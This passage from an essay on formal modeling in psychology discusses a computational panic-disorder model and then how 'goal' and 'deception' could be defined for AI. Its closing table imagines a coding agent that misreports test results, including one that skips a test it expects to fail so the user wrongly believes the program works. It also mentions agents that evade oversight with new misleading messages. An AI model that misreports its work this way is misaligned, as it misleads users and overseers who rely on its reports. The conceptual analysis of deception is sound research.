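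Some differences come from the computer implementation, not the theory. Robinaugh and colleagues update beliefs only once a day, mainly to save computation, although they add that sleep plays a role in this kind of learning. *The Rewards and Hazards of Computer Simulations* warns that code can also differ from the intended theory by accident. For example, the panic model's supplement says homeostatic feedback lies between 0 and 1, but with the stated rate of decay, feedback would approach 2 if arousal stayed high. Feedback takes nearly half an hour of continuous high arousal to pass 1, so the slip hardly matters for an ordinary attack. Nobody could have found such a slip in a verbal theory. Robinaugh, Haslbeck and Ryan, in *A Computational Model of Panic Disorder*, have also published the code, so anyone can look for others.

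### Whether psychology is ready for formal theories

In *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, Eronen and Bringmann (2021) argue that good theories are scarce because they are extremely hard to develop. Psychology has too few robust phenomena for theories to explain, researchers often can't be sure that they are measuring what they intend to, and psychological causes are hard to isolate. Writing a theory as equations doesn't remove any of these obstacles.

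The panic model faces at least two difficulties. Its equations give perceived threat a value between 0 and 1, but researchers measure it mainly through what people report, and nobody knows which report corresponds to 0.5. *Towards formal models of psychopathological traits that explain symptom trajectories* adds that perceived threat itself needs explaining, for instance by how people use memories to judge whether something is dangerous. The theory's central claim, that catastrophic thoughts cause panic attacks, is also uncertain. An experiment with anxiety-inducing word pairs, reported in *The Weight of Cognitions in Panic*, found no support for it. The experiment is weak evidence against the theory because it didn't track physical symptoms continuously, but the model's success in simulation can't make up for the missing experimental support.

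A defender can reply that formal models help researchers decide what to measure. In the panic model, for example, the tipping point depends on whether perceived threat rises gradually with arousal or jumps at some point, which gives researchers a reason to find out which happens. Grahek and colleagues (2021), in *Anatomy of a Psychological Theory*, recommend combining computational modeling with construct validation, which checks whether a measure captures the intended concept. The 2024 version of the panic model's paper also calls for more rigorous descriptive research, which partly accepts Eronen and Bringmann's point.

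Formal models can also give a false sense of precision. The panic model has more than 30 numerical parameters, and most of their default values are round numbers, so its figure of fourteen minutes for an attack is only as reliable as those values. The qualitative result, that there is a tipping point and that it is lower for people who fear their own arousal, is more credible because it doesn't depend on exact values.

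Free parameters can also make a formal theory nearly as flexible as a verbal one. Oberauer and Lewandowsky discuss models in which visual memory divides a fixed number of units among the objects a person is trying to remember. Averaging over those units implies that precision falls with the square root of the number of objects, so it is half as high for four objects as for one. Some modelers replaced the square root with an adjustable power. Their models fit the data better, but the decline no longer followed from the theory's core assumptions.

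*Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it* argues that uncritical modeling might make the crisis worse. Several formal theories can fit the same evidence, and when a prediction fails, the mathematics doesn't show which assumption is wrong. *There Is No Theory Crisis in Psychological Science* rejects the idea of a crisis, maintaining that psychological theories have had these shortcomings for decades and always will, because the subject is so complex. The behavioral scientist Daniel Nettle agrees that formalization exposes tacit assumptions but also sees an argument against formalizing theories.

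It is too early to say that formal modeling has improved theories of panic. Psychologists already knew about the phenomena that the model reproduces, and 30 parameters give a modeler a lot of room to match them. Predicting something new is a harder test, and when the paper appeared in *Psychological Review* in November 2024, researchers still had to investigate the model's new predictions.

### Formal versions of "goal" and "deception"

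Arguments about advanced AI depend on words that are at least as vague as "perceived threat". The models of power-seeking already define "power" in several competing ways, and "goal" also has several meanings. It can mean the reward function that a modeler assigns to a robot, the utility function that best fits a system's choices, or whatever the system keeps working toward despite obstacles. A system's goal under one definition can differ from its goal under another. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, for example, fitted utilities predicted what language models chose but not how hard they worked.

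"Deception" has at least three plausible formal versions. A system might deceive a user if its message gives the user a false belief, if it asserts something it represents as false, or if it chooses a message because of the false belief the message will cause. Suppose a coding agent reports on its tests:

| What the agent does | Causes a false belief | Asserts what it represents as false | Chooses the message for the false belief |
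|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the results and tells the user that every test passed. The user believes it. | Yes | No | No |
| Registers a failure but repeats "all tests passed" out of habit. The user checks and isn't fooled. | No | Yes | No |
| Skips a test it expects to fail and truthfully reports that the tests it ran passed, so that the user will think the program works. | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a researcher defines deception as asserting what the system represents as false, then proves that a certain kind of training removes all of it. Even if the proof is correct, the agent in the third row could still mislead its user, because the result holds only for deception as formally defined. To apply the result to deception as the verbal theory uses the word, the researcher needs a separate argument that the definition captures whatever made deception worrying.

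That argument depends on who is worried and why. A user who relies on the test report needs protection from false beliefs however they arise, so the first definition fits best. Someone worried about AI systems evading oversight has more reason to use the third definition, because an agent that chooses messages for their effect on the user may find another misleading message when developers block one.
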